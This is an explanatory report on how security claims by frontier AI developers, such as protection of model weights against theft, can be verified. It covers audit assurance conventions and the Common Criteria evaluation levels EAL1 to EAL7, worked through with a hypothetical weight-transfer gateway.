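# Assurance levels, evaluation depth and the verification of AI developers' security claims

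## What does it mean to verify a security claim?

A security claim is a statement that a product or an organisation protects named assets against named threats. Verifying it means finding out whether it is true. Buyers, regulators and insurers seldom have the time or access to do this themselves, so they rely on someone else's check, and its thoroughness matters a good deal. An assurance level is a grade for how thorough the check was. The Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products, has seven grades, EAL1 to EAL7.

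*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed four grades of a similar kind for audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that build general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Such a company can most easily give an auditor policies, diagrams, records and access to staff who will answer questions. Whether that is enough to settle a security claim depends on what the claim contains, and even a one-line claim contains several statements.

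### A claim about model weights

Suppose a developer publishes the claim "An organised criminal group could not steal our model weights." California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. The act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

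Training produces the weights, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want them. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took an estimated thousands of years of graphics-processor time and a reported $78 million; the reported figure for Google's Gemini Ultra was nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights skips all of that and needs only the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them anyway. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The stolen copy also runs without the developer's content filters and misuse monitoring, which stay on the developer's servers.

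Weights are easier to defend than research know-how in one respect. They fill terabytes of storage and can be kept on a small number of secured servers, whereas know-how also sits in documents, chat messages and people's heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, 2026). But customers expect to use the model online at any hour, so the developer cannot simply disconnect those servers. RAND listed 38 ways to get at the weights and reported that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. These methods include cracking passwords, exploiting out-of-date software, bribery, extortion, planting job applicants and armed break-ins. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

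A full public description of a developer's defences would help a thief, who could learn from it where the copies are kept, who can reach them and which alarms to avoid. RAND accepted that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share. California's act, in AGORA's text, also allows a developer to redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those same concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. The act also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives a developer a reason to word its statements carefully, but the public still cannot check what was redacted.

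### Four statements inside one sentence

Take a single control, meaning a safeguard of any kind, technical or procedural. The developer has a rule that nobody can copy weights off a server until a second engineer approves the request. For this control to support the claim about the criminal group, four things have to be true, and each calls for its own evidence:

- the developer designed the control;
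- the control exists;
- it works every day;
- it defeats the named attacker.

Documents are good evidence of design. An assessor can read the policy and the system diagrams and judge whether the rule makes sense, whether it covers backup copies, and whether an engineer could approve his own request from a second account. But a policy can be well written even if nobody ever installed the approval step on the server.

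To establish that a security control exists on a server, somebody has to look at the server. The *Assessment Cases Overview* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is guidance for assessors of federal information systems, explicitly distinguishes reading documentation about a mechanism from watching a process run or inspecting the mechanism directly to see whether it is configured as intended. An assessor can do both, and can also interview staff and run tests, but these methods differ in what they can show.

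Inspecting a server on one day reveals little about whether a control works during the rest of the year. Suppose an engineer switches off the approval step for copying model weights during an outage and forgets to switch it back on. The policy and the software are still in place, but the control does nothing for the next five weeks. Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for the general problem, in which settings change after an audit, sometimes in ways that look minor, and the audit's conclusion no longer applies to the running system. Evidence that a control operates day to day therefore has to cover a period of time and all the systems the control applies to. Here, an assessor would want months of copying requests, the approval for each, and a record of every settings change on all the machines that hold the weights.

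The claim also concerns what the criminal group can do. Even if the approval step works perfectly on every server every night, the group may still bribe both engineers or find an older copy of the weights on a less protected machine. Both routes are on RAND's list. The relevant evidence for this part of the claim is an attempt to steal the weights by people with skills and resources like the group's or, failing that, a careful analysis of every route open to the group. One successful theft would refute "could not steal", while a failed attempt only makes the claim more credible, to a degree that depends on how hard the testers tried.

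The words "could not" can also refer to either a single attempt or many. RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation was to succeed with a given method, and warned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of operations. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A developer might honestly believe that no particular gang is likely to get in, yet still face a substantial risk that one of several gangs will succeed over a few years.

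Confidence in the four parts multiplies in a similar way. Imagine an assessor who is 95% sure that the design is sound, 90% sure that the control exists if the design is sound, 80% sure that it works every day if it exists, and 70% sure that it stops the group if it works every day. Her confidence in the whole is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 48%. The numbers are made up. The 48% is her confidence that this one control does its job, not the chance that the weights are safe, because real defences have several layers and may hold even if one control fails. Another month with the policy documents could raise her confidence in the design to 99%, but the product would still be only about 50%.

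### Strong protection and thorough checking

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a claim is true. It is different from security itself, but the two are easy to confuse because both come in levels and a higher level of either sounds better.

A developer might keep its weights in a guarded room with no internet connection, vet everyone who enters and log every keystroke. If the only outsider who ever checked any of this spent an afternoon with the security policy, the protection is strong but the assurance is low, because customers may be very safe but have little reason to believe it. A smaller developer might claim only that an amateur using well-known hacking tools from the internet cannot reach its weights. Suppose an independent laboratory spends three months testing that claim, attacking the company with those tools and inspecting every server that holds a copy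 of the weights, and finds it true. Customers then have high assurance of modest protection, and they know that the claim does not cover attacks by a professional criminal gang.

Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Their assurance levels indicate how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, whether or not it is favorable.

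Security levels belong to a separate family of grades, those for strength, and are defined by how capable an attacker the protection should stop. RAND drew up five for model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later drew up five for research know-how and associated the third with insiders and organised cybercrime, roughly the kind of opponent in the invented claim. A developer that announces it has reached a security level is making a security claim, which is separate from how well anyone has checked it.

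Thoroughness has two dimensions, which NIST calls depth and coverage. Depth is how rigorously an assessor examines each item, and coverage is how many of the relevant items she examines. She could read one server's configuration line by line or glance at the configurations of all 900 servers, and in either case she could reasonably report that "we examined the configuration". If one server holds a poorly protected copy of the model weights, she will miss it if she studies only a different server, and she might miss it if she only glances at each one.

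### Who does the checking

Standards bodies classify verification by the checker's relation to what is being checked. BSI, the British standards body, distinguishes first-, second- and third-party assessment.

In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the developer's security team examines the developer's own controls. No one has better access than this team, which knows where the old copies are and which rules people ignore when they are busy. But the team also works for the company whose claim it is assessing. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure that can follow, with staff having to narrow the scope of a review or sign off early so that a product can launch on time.

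In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone acting for it does the checking. A bank that wants to build on the developer's model, for example, may send a long questionnaire and then have two engineers visit. The bank wants the truth because it would share the losses from a mistake, and a large contract gives it the leverage to press for answers. But it is likely to care mainly about its own data and the service it pays for. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can defend its public interface well while its weight storage remains comparatively exposed. A customer who examines only the interface could therefore be satisfied despite that weakness. Each further customer also has to repeat the assessment or do without one.

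A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both developer and customer. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls it certification when it ends in a written assurance that the item assessed meets specific requirements. Many outsiders can then rely on a single assessment. But third parties frequently lack the access they need to judge the risk, and see mainly what the developer chooses to show them. When access is good, the results can be useful. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American government AI institutes before the release of new models, which found problems that the developers then fixed. They reserve the word "audit" for third-party work with deep and secure access to non-public information, which is meant to combine the insider's view with the outsider's independence.

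### "Limited" and "reasonable" assurance

Accountants have long had to tell outsiders how far to trust a company's statements about itself, and they have standard terms for doing so. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets the rules for subjects other than past financial results, such as a company's compliance with a law. Every engagement under this standard has at least three parties: the one responsible for the subject matter, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the report. The practitioner cannot be the responsible party, so even a careful self-assessment does not count as assurance under the standard.

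The IAASB distinguishes two kinds of assurance engagement by how much risk remains that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion about a materially wrong statement. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level, which is not zero. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work and a greater risk may remain, but the result must still raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential".

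A reader can tell the two apart by the grammar. Reasonable assurance comes as a positive opinion and limited assurance as a double negative. Applied to the developer's claim, the range of possible conclusions looks roughly like this:

| Conclusion | When the practitioner gives it | How it would read |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Evidence leaves an acceptably low risk of error | "In our opinion", the developer's statement about its weights is "fairly stated" in all material respects |
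| Limited assurance | Less work, and a greater risk of error | "Nothing has come to our attention" that makes us believe the statement is materially wrong |
| Qualified | Something material is wrong, but the effect is not pervasive | Either of the above, "except for" a matter that the report describes |
| Adverse | The fault is both material and pervasive | The statement "does not present fairly" how the developer protects its weights |
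| Disclaimer | The practitioner could not get enough evidence, and the gap is material and pervasive | "We do not express a conclusion" |

A statement that nothing came to the practitioner's attention is informative only to the extent that she looked, and the IAASB lets her use her professional judgement to decide how much work makes a limited engagement meaningful. Two practitioners could sign the same statement after very different amounts of work, so the report's description of the basis for the conclusion matters as much as the conclusion. Relying on what the practitioner notices is a serious weakness for a claim about theft, because competent thieves try to avoid detection. The IAASB counts deliberate misstatements and omissions as misstatements, alongside honest errors, but a brief engagement is still much more likely to catch careless errors than deliberate deception.

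A practitioner cannot yet reach either kind of conclusion about the claim that "an organised criminal group could not steal our model weights". She needs criteria, the IAASB's term for the benchmarks against which she measures the subject matter, and the claim comes with none. The developer has not specified how many people are in the group, how much money and time they have, or whether one of them already works for the developer. Nor has it specified whether the weights include last year's model or the copy on a cloud provider's machines. Until it does so in writing, two honest assessors could examine the same company and correctly reach opposite conclusions.

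## How does the Common Criteria turn a claim into something testable?

A vendor that wants a Common Criteria certificate must state in writing what its product protects and against whom, and the laboratory examines that document as well as the product. The standard covers IT products, not the companies that make or use them, so an evaluation can cover only one piece of an AI developer's defences at a time.

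### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. Its grades ran from D up to A1, and each combined a set of security features with a degree of checking. A vendor could not have a simple product checked to the highest standard, because A1 also required features that a simple product lacked.

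France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom published the *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC) in 1991. The vendor stated what the product did, and evaluators separately graded their confidence in that statement from E0 to E6, so a modest claim could now get a very thorough check. North American and European governments then merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which first appeared in 1996 and became an ISO standard in 1999.

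For years the participating governments wrote the Common Criteria and ISO published it afterwards, but the 2022 edition began at ISO and the governments then issued it as CC:2022. ISO (2026) has since replaced its version with a fifth edition, dated May 2026, that mostly revises terminology, adjusts the rules on conformance claims and corrects mistakes. Certificates from 2026 in *Current certifications*, a list kept by the evaluation company Combitech, still cite CC:2022.

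### Drawing the boundary

Suppose a vendor sells AI developers a gateway, which each buyer installs as the only permitted route for model weights out of a computing cluster. An engineer asks the gateway to send a file of weights, a second engineer approves the request, and the gateway sends the file. The vendor wants a certificate for version 3.2.

The vendor first has to decide what the laboratory will evaluate. This target of evaluation is an exact set of hardware and software, usually with its manual. Under Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022), it can be a whole product, part of a product or several products together, and the examples given include gateways. This vendor includes the appliance, the software and the manual, but leaves out the remote support function, which lets its technicians log in from outside. In the manual for the evaluated version, the vendor tells buyers to keep this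 function switched off, since no laboratory has examined the product with it on.

Everything outside the boundary belongs to the operational environment. For the gateway, this includes the servers in the cluster, the cables, the directory of staff accounts and the administrators who set the gateway up.

A vendor may have only part of a product evaluated, provided it does not present the result as an evaluation of the whole. But public catalogues often list the product by its ordinary name, so the Common Criteria warns buyers not to conclude from such a listing that a laboratory evaluated the entire product. The security target shows how much of the product was evaluated.

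### Writing the security target

The security target is the document that states the security claims made about a product. In the outline in atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), it identifies the product, describes the security problem and then states the objectives meant to solve it. The problem consists of threats, any rules that an organisation or a law imposes, and assumptions about the environment. A threat has three parts: someone or something that could do harm, the harmful action, and the asset that would be harmed, so naming only "hackers" would not be enough.

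The gateway's security target might include these entries, in plain words:

| Type of entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Threat 1 | An engineer with a valid account, acting alone, sends a copy of the weights out through the gateway |
| Threat 2 | An outsider who controls a server in the cluster changes the destination of a transfer after the engineers approve it |
| Assumption 1 | No other connection can carry weights out of the cluster |
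| Assumption 2 | The gateway's administrators are competent and trustworthy |
| Assumption 3 | Each engineer has exactly one account |
| Requirement 1 | The gateway sends a file only if one account requested the transfer and a different account approved it |
| Requirement 2 | The gateway refuses a transfer if the file or destination differs from what the approver saw |
| Requirement 3 | The gateway locks an account after three failed logins in a row |

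Assumption 1, that the gateway is the only way out of the cluster, is easy to overlook. The gateway is worth buying only if this assumption holds, but testing the gateway can't establish it because it is a fact about the buyer's cluster. If an electrician later connects the cluster to the office network, the gateway will still work correctly, but the weights can leave through the new connection.

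Assumption 3 is needed because the gateway identifies accounts, not the people using them. A laboratory can test whether a transfer involved two different accounts, but the buyer has to hand out accounts carefully to ensure that they belong to two different engineers.

The security objectives come between the problem and the requirements. The product must meet some of them, such as "release weights only with a second approval", and its environment must meet the others, such as "give each engineer one account". The evaluators check whether the product meets its objectives, but they do not check the environment.

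The vendor then translates the product's objectives into functional requirements, which describe what the product must do. Where possible, the vendor must use components from the standard's catalogue, which are sentences with blanks. One component reads, in essence, that the product "shall detect when" a given number of "unsuccessful authentication attempts occur", and the vendor fills in the number. In another, the vendor picks from a list, such as the encrypted connections the product supports. The vendor may also make a requirement stricter by adding detail, or use the same component twice with different details. Once the blanks are filled, the requirement is specific enough for an evaluator to test, for example by typing three wrong passwords and seeing whether the account locks.

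Each functional requirement must trace back to an objective, and each objective to some part of the problem. The vendor must also argue that the requirements are enough to achieve the objectives. Requirement 3 addresses Threat 1, because an engineer who guesses a colleague's password can approve his own request. If the vendor listed Threat 2 but deleted Requirement 2, the evaluator could see from the documents, before testing the appliance, that no requirement addressed that threat.

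Assurance requirements are a separate list that describes how to check the product: which design documents the vendor must hand over, how much testing the evaluator must do, and how hard she must look for weaknesses. Vendors usually choose a ready-made package of these requirements, and the best-known packages are EAL1 to EAL7. A longer list gives the buyer better reasons to believe that the gateway meets its functional requirements, but it doesn't change what the gateway can stop.

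The two lists should still fit each other. One mismatch the Common Criteria describes is a security target that names very capable attackers but requires little or no vulnerability analysis. At EAL1, the lowest level, the security target can be much less detailed. Part 5 of the Common Criteria lets the vendor list functional requirements without deriving them from threats, so a buyer learns what the product does but not which attacks it is meant to stop.

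### From the laboratory to the certificate

The evaluator, who works for a licensed laboratory, checks whether the measures in the security target, if they all worked, would counter the threats, and whether the gateway works as the security target describes. She does the first check by examining the security target itself, and a product cannot pass unless this document does. For the second, she needs the gateway and usually also the vendor's design documents and test results.

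The evaluator's instructions come from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, which breaks the job into small checks known as work units. For the gateway, one work unit might have her check that the design documents describe every interface, including the administrator's console and the port for software updates. Another might have her repeat some of the vendor's tests. She would then devise her own, perhaps sending an approval and a changed destination at the same moment to see which the gateway processes first. She also attacks the product, and how hard she tries depends on the attacker it is supposed to resist.

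The evaluator judges each work unit as pass, fail or, while evidence is missing, inconclusive. The overall verdict is pass if the product meets all the assurance requirements and fail otherwise, so a vendor cannot make up for a missing design document with excellent test results.

Many of these checks call for expert judgement, and the Common Criteria acknowledges that experts may differ. The evaluator therefore sends a report to the authority that runs the national evaluation scheme. A certification body can then inspect the results independently before it issues a certificate. According to the Cyber Centre's *Common Criteria*, a Canadian government page, the certification body also produces a report detailing the results.

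According to Young's University of Texas lecture *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a certificate means that the government behind it believes a paid laboratory did its work carefully and in good faith. The government does not promise that the product is secure or that it suits any particular buyer.

The certification body does not have to be a government agency. In the European Union, the national schemes lost the power to issue new certificates in March 2026, and a common scheme, EUCC, replaced them. According to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, the company's own certification body is accredited and authorised under the new scheme and has approved two atsec laboratories, one in Sweden and one in Germany, to work on its projects. The evaluation and the certification body's review of it can therefore both be done under the atsec name.

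A certificate can also count abroad, but members of the international recognition arrangement need to recognise it only up to a certain level. Young's undated lecture gives that level as EAL4. A 2014 revision lowered it to EAL2, or EAL4 if the product follows a set of requirements developed jointly under the arrangement. QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, puts the number of member countries at 31 and overstates recognition by describing a certificate from one as accepted in all the others without retesting. If the gateway's vendor paid for an EAL5 evaluation, a foreign government could disregard most of the extra work. Recognition also doesn't change the security target, so a buyer in another country gets the same boundary and the same three assumptions.

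### The bribed administrator

Suppose a criminal group bribes one of the gateway's administrators. She creates two fake engineer accounts, then uses one to request a transfer of the weights to the group's server and the other to approve it. The request and approval come from different accounts, the file and destination match what the approver saw, and nobody has mistyped a password. The gateway therefore meets all three of its requirements even though it sends the weights to the criminals.

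Testing those requirements would not reveal the problem, because the gateway has not malfunctioned. Assumption 2 in the security target is that no administrators are dishonest. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators take assumptions as true, and these are "not tested in any way". The bribed administrator therefore doesn't count as a threat, and no objective has to address her, so evaluators have no requirement to test and no verdict to give. The certificate is valid but gives the buyer no information about this attack.

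Suppose the vendor strikes out Assumption 2 and adds the threat that a dishonest administrator, acting alone, sends the weights out. The security target then needs a matching requirement, such as that a second administrator must confirm every new account. The evaluator would log in as one administrator and try to create an account by herself. If version 3.2 lets her, it fails. The same gateway, examined by the same laboratory at the same EAL, would pass or fail depending on one line the vendor wrote.

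A successful evaluation supports the conditional claim that if the product meets its requirements and the environment meets its objectives, then together they counter the listed threats. The laboratory supplies evidence for the first condition and leaves the second to the buyer. In the standard's example, the environment must ensure that administrators do not behave maliciously. The standard suggests that the buyer could write penalties for malicious behaviour into administrators' contracts, though this would not form part of the evaluation. Such penalties may deter some administrators from taking bribes, but they are not evidence that none has done so.

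This division makes sense because a vendor that sells to fifty companies cannot vouch for the staff of any of them. Checking everything would also be expensive, and another evaluation may already have covered some of the surrounding equipment. The Common Criteria allows a vendor to make assumptions only about the environment, never about how its own product behaves, and evaluators can object to unrealistic ones. Its examples of misleading product descriptions include a firewall that is secure only if everyone who connects through it is benign. By that standard, our vendor could hardly assume that all engineers are honest and still call its product a gateway for controlling them. Trust in administrators, by contrast, is usually assumed, although the degree of trust varies from one security target to another.

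A vendor can also move part of its own product into the environment. For example, the gateway may rely on an encryption library whose supplier refuses to show anyone the source code. If the laboratory cannot get the evidence to evaluate the library, the library counts as part of the environment. The security target must then state, as an objective for the environment, that the library works as intended, which the buyer is less able to check than the laboratory was.

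Before relying on a certificate, a buyer therefore needs to check whether the threats in the security target are the ones it worries about, whether its own site meets the objectives for the environment, and whether its staff follow the manual. If any answer is no, the Common Criteria advises against relying on the assurance. An AI developer does not answer these questions for its customers by showing them the gateway's certificate.

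The certificate can also go out of date. On 21 July 2026 the Cyber Centre warned that a critical vulnerability affected a certified version of a Cisco router and advised users to move to a later release. When someone finds such a flaw, the vendor can fix the product or, under the Common Criteria, change the security target so that the flaw falls outside the evaluation. Either way, the old result may no longer hold, and a buyer who wants continued assurance needs a new evaluation.

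### Whose claim is it?

So far the vendor has chosen the threats and the assumptions. It knows better than anyone which tests its product will pass, and it can write the security target to match. Combitech's list includes an OpenText login product at EAL3 and Kyocera office printers at EAL2, each with some additional assurance requirements. Each company sponsored the evaluation of its own product, and both entries under protection profile are "None". Even if the evaluations were excellent, buyers have to read each security target to find out what the company decided to claim, and they cannot compare two such products by their EALs alone.

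A protection profile is a reusable set of requirements that someone other than the vendor can write for a type of product, such as firewalls or smart cards. It includes its own threats and assumptions. A government or a group of users can write one for its purchases, and a laboratory can evaluate the profile before any vendor uses it. Vendors then write security targets that must conform to the whole profile.

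The author of a profile chooses how closely vendors must follow it:

- Demonstrable conformance lets a vendor use different wording if its security target is equivalent to the profile or more demanding.
- Strict conformance requires everything in the profile and lets the vendor add to it. The vendor may add an assumption only if this does not take over a job that the profile gives to the product.
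- Exact conformance requires the profile's threats, assumptions and requirements and allows no others, apart from options that the profile itself offers.

Suppose several AI developers jointly write a protection profile for weight gateways that lists a dishonest administrator as a threat the gateway must counter. Under any of the three conformance types, the vendor of gateway version 3.2 can no longer simply assume that administrators are honest. It can either add a confirmation step for new accounts or give up the claim of conformance, which buyers may have made a condition of purchase.

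Exact conformance forbids a vendor from claiming more than the profile asks. The 2022 edition wrote it into the standard, and the United States now relies on it instead of EALs. It is meant to keep out claims that the profile's writers never considered. Every conforming product is then evaluated against the same list of requirements, which makes products much easier to compare. The drawback is that a vendor whose gateway also detects weights disguised as ordinary log files cannot include that feature in the security target unless the profile provides for it. Buyers who want credit for such extras are better off with strict conformance.

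Vendors of similar products can also write a profile to set a minimum for their market, and they may well choose a minimum that their products already meet. Buyers who write a profile can leave out threats too. Working out the security problem falls outside the Common Criteria, so the evaluation of a profile can show that its parts are consistent, but not that it considers the right attackers. If the AI developers write in their profile that administrators are trustworthy, every gateway on the market can conform to it exactly and still let a bribed administrator send out the weights.

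## What does each level from EAL1 to EAL7 add?

The gateway's vendor also chooses how thoroughly the laboratory checks its claims, usually by naming one of the seven EALs. Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines these levels and describes the scale as a balance between the assurance a buyer gets and the cost and feasibility of getting it. ISO published a second edition of Part 5, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in April. Its final draft, from September 2025, kept the same component numbers at every level.

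### How a level is built

A level is a package, meaning a fixed list of assurance components. Each component is a small group of duties for the vendor and the evaluator, with a code such as AVA_VAN.3. AVA stands for the class, or broad area of work, which is vulnerability assessment. VAN stands for the family within that class, which is vulnerability analysis. The number is the component's rank in its family, so AVA_VAN.3 is more demanding than AVA_VAN.2.

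The EALs draw on five other classes. ADV covers the design evidence, AGD the manuals, ASE the security target and ATE the tests. ALC, "life-cycle support", covers how the vendor builds, stores and ships the product.

Each EAL contains at most one component from any family. Higher levels replace components with higher-ranked ones from the same family or add components from new families. By a count of the standard's tables, EAL1 has 13 components, EAL2 has 19, EAL3 has 22, EAL4 has 24, EAL5 has 25, and EAL6 and EAL7 have 26 each. The largest increase, six components, is from EAL1 to EAL2. The EAL numbers only rank the levels, and nothing in the standard implies that EAL6 gives twice the assurance of EAL3.

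The Common Criteria describes higher-ranked components as increasing scope, depth or rigour. Scope is roughly what NIST calls "coverage". For example, an evaluation might cover 40 of the vendor's 400 tests or all of them. Depth here means only the level of detail, so the evaluator can check tests of the whole gateway, of its separate modules or of the code inside a module. Rigour is how strictly the vendor has to express its evidence, from ordinary English to mathematics.

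### The seven levels side by side

The table shows the main components in six areas. A dash means that the level asks for nothing of that kind.

| Level | Design evidence | Source code | Development site | Vendor's tests | Evaluator's tests | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic specification of functions and interfaces (ADV_FSP.1) | – | – | – | Tests against the specification (ATE_IND.1) | Search of public sources and penetration tests (AVA_VAN.1) |
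| EAL2 | Adds the security architecture and a basic design (ADV_ARC.1, ADV_TDS.1) | – | – | Tests based on the specification (ATE_FUN.1) | Own tests and a sample of the vendor's (ATE_IND.2) | Analysis of the design; basic attacker (AVA_VAN.2) |
| EAL3 | Architectural design (ADV_TDS.2) | – | Security measures (ALC_DVS.1) | Fuller coverage, and tests of the basic design (ATE_COV.2, ATE_DPT.1) | As EAL2 | As EAL2 |
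| EAL4 | Complete interfaces and modular design (ADV_FSP.4, ADV_TDS.3) | A subset of the code (ADV_IMP.1) | As EAL3 | As EAL3 | As EAL2 | Enhanced-basic attacker (AVA_VAN.3) |
| EAL5 | Semi-formal specification and design; well-structured internals (ADV_FSP.5, ADV_TDS.4, ADV_INT.2) | As EAL4 | As EAL3 | Tests of separate modules (ATE_DPT.3) | As EAL2 | Moderate attacker (AVA_VAN.4) |
| EAL6 | Adds a formal model; simpler internals (ADV_SPM.1, ADV_INT.3) | Complete mapping between code and design (ADV_IMP.2) | Sufficient security measures (ALC_DVS.2) | Rigorous coverage, ordered tests (ATE_COV.3, ATE_FUN.2) | As EAL2 | High attacker (AVA_VAN.5) |
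| EAL7 | Adds a formal specification and formal high-level design (ADV_FSP.6, ADV_TDS.6) | As EAL6 | As EAL6 | Tests down to the code (ATE_DPT.4) | Own tests and all of the vendor's (ATE_IND.3) | As EAL6 |

The last column groups attackers into bands by attack potential, a score for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs.

At EAL1, the evaluator takes the product as a customer would receive it, tests whether its security functions work, searches public sources for known weaknesses and tries to break in. Under the standard, a laboratory is meant to be able to do this without the vendor's help and "for minimal outlay", so a customer could in principle pay for the evaluation. The result shows that the product behaves as its documentation describes, which is enough under the standard where the threats do not look serious. Only reading the vendor's documents and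 interviewing its engineers would fall short of EAL1, because EAL1 requires testing the product.

EAL2 requires the vendor to cooperate by handing over design information and the results of its own tests. The evaluator repeats some of those tests and runs others she has devised. She now uses the design as well as public sources to search for weaknesses, and she has to show that the product resists an attacker in the lowest band. The standard does not expect this to demand more effort from the vendor than good commercial practice already does. It also suggests EAL2 for older products whose full development records are no longer readily available.

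EAL3 uses the same vulnerability component as EAL2, so a buyer who asks for EAL3 hoping to keep out a more capable thief gets no new evidence that the product would resist one. The evaluator does learn more about how completely the vendor tested the product's security functions and how it protects the product from tampering during development.

EAL4 has the same test components as EAL3, but the evaluator receives much more information about the product's internals. This includes a complete description of the interfaces, a breakdown of the product into modules and, for the first time, the "implementation representation", which for software means the source code. The vendor must provide the code for all the security functions, but the evaluator's analysis uses only a subset of it, so an EAL4 certificate does not show that anyone outside the company has read all the code.

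According to the standard, EAL4 is also the highest level that is economically feasible for an existing product line. A vendor aiming for EAL5 has probably designed the product for that level, because EAL5 requires well-structured internals and rearranging the modules of a finished product is expensive.

From EAL2 to EAL6, the evaluator confirms only a sample of the vendor's test results. Suppose the gateway's vendor reports 400 passes, and four are wrong. If the evaluator repeats 40 tests chosen at random, she has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the four. Evaluators can improve those odds by choosing the tests that matter most, but they repeat every test only at EAL7.

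### What a plus sign means

A vendor can add components to an EAL or replace some with higher-ranked ones. The standard calls this augmentation, and catalogues often mark it with a plus sign, as in EAL4+. The vendor must justify the usefulness of each addition. The Common Criteria does not recognise an EAL with a component removed. A vendor also cannot augment an EAL if its security target claims exact conformance to a protection profile.

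The plus sign in "EAL4+" does not show what the vendor added. Suppose the gateway meets every requirement of EAL5 except the one for well-structured internals (ADV_INT.2). The vendor cannot claim EAL5, but it can claim EAL4 augmented with the other six components that distinguish EAL5 from EAL4. A competitor that added one modest component to EAL4 could also advertise "EAL4+".

With augmentation, a product may also have to resist a stronger attacker than a product at a higher level does. For example, EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5 requires more resistance to attack than ordinary EAL5, which only requires AVA_VAN.4. A buyer worried about skilled thieves should probably look at the AVA_VAN number before the EAL.

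None of the seven levels includes flaw remediation (ALC_FLR), a common addition that covers how the vendor deals with security flaws found in its product. The two certificates from Combitech's list mentioned earlier both add it, with ALC_FLR.3 for the OpenText login product and ALC_FLR.2 for the Kyocera printers. These additions are useful to buyers, but neither required the laboratory to attack the product any harder. A product can reach even EAL7 without any check of how its vendor would handle flaws discovered later.

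### Semi-formal and formal evidence

The gateway's main rule, written in English, is "send a file only after a second engineer has approved it". This wording does not specify what should happen if someone edits the destination after the approval.

Semi-formal evidence uses a restricted notation in which every symbol has a fixed meaning. The vendor might draw a table with a row for each state of a transfer, such as requested, approved or sent, and a column for each action, such as approve, edit or send. Each cell gives the resulting state. If the cell for editing an approved transfer is empty, the evaluator can see that the designers forgot this case.

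Formal evidence uses a notation with a mathematical meaning, so that the vendor can prove things about the design. Call a transfer *t* "cleared" when the gateway is ready to send it, and let its contents be the file and the destination. The rule then becomes:

cleared(*t*) ⇒ requester(*t*) ≠ approver(*t*) and contents(*t*) = approved contents(*t*)

The vendor first shows that the rule holds when the gateway starts, which is trivial because no transfer is cleared yet. It then shows that no action can break the rule:

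- Requesting a transfer creates one that is not cleared, so the rule still holds.
- Approving a transfer clears it only if the two accounts differ, and records the contents the approver saw, so the rule still holds.
- Editing a cleared transfer changes its contents. If the transfer stays cleared, the contents no longer match the approved ones and the proof fails.

The designers therefore have to make every edit cancel the approval. Once they do, the proof covers every possible sequence of requests, approvals and edits in the model, including ones no tester would think of.

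EAL5 adds semi-formal descriptions, and EAL6 adds a formal model. The names of the levels reflect this, though the 2022 text confusingly headed EAL5 "semi-formally verified". The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), whose corrections are mostly mandatory, removed "verified" from EAL5. From EAL6, the vendor must also show that the properties it proved for the model hold for the real product's specification. A semi-formal demonstration is enough at EAL6, but EAL7 requires a formal proof.

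The Maintenance Board made a larger correction to what the model must include. Part 5 originally described a formal model of "select" security policies. The corrected text describes a formal representation of the product's security functionality, in line with the rewritten component in Part 3. ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, takes this to mean the entire security functionality and acknowledges that such a model can be too much work for complex products. During the transition to CC:2022, it therefore allows vendors to model only the parts that matter most for assurance. According to TrustCB's *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*, the model for one type of security chip must cover at least memory management and code loading, where the chip has these functions.

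For now, a European EAL6 certificate may rest on a formal model of only part of the product. The governments behind the standard nonetheless say in Common Criteria's *Publications* that EALs from different versions of the standard are equivalent when a vendor builds a product on a component that already has a certificate. Vendors therefore don't have to repeat old evaluations, but a buyer who cares about the proof still has to find out what it covered.

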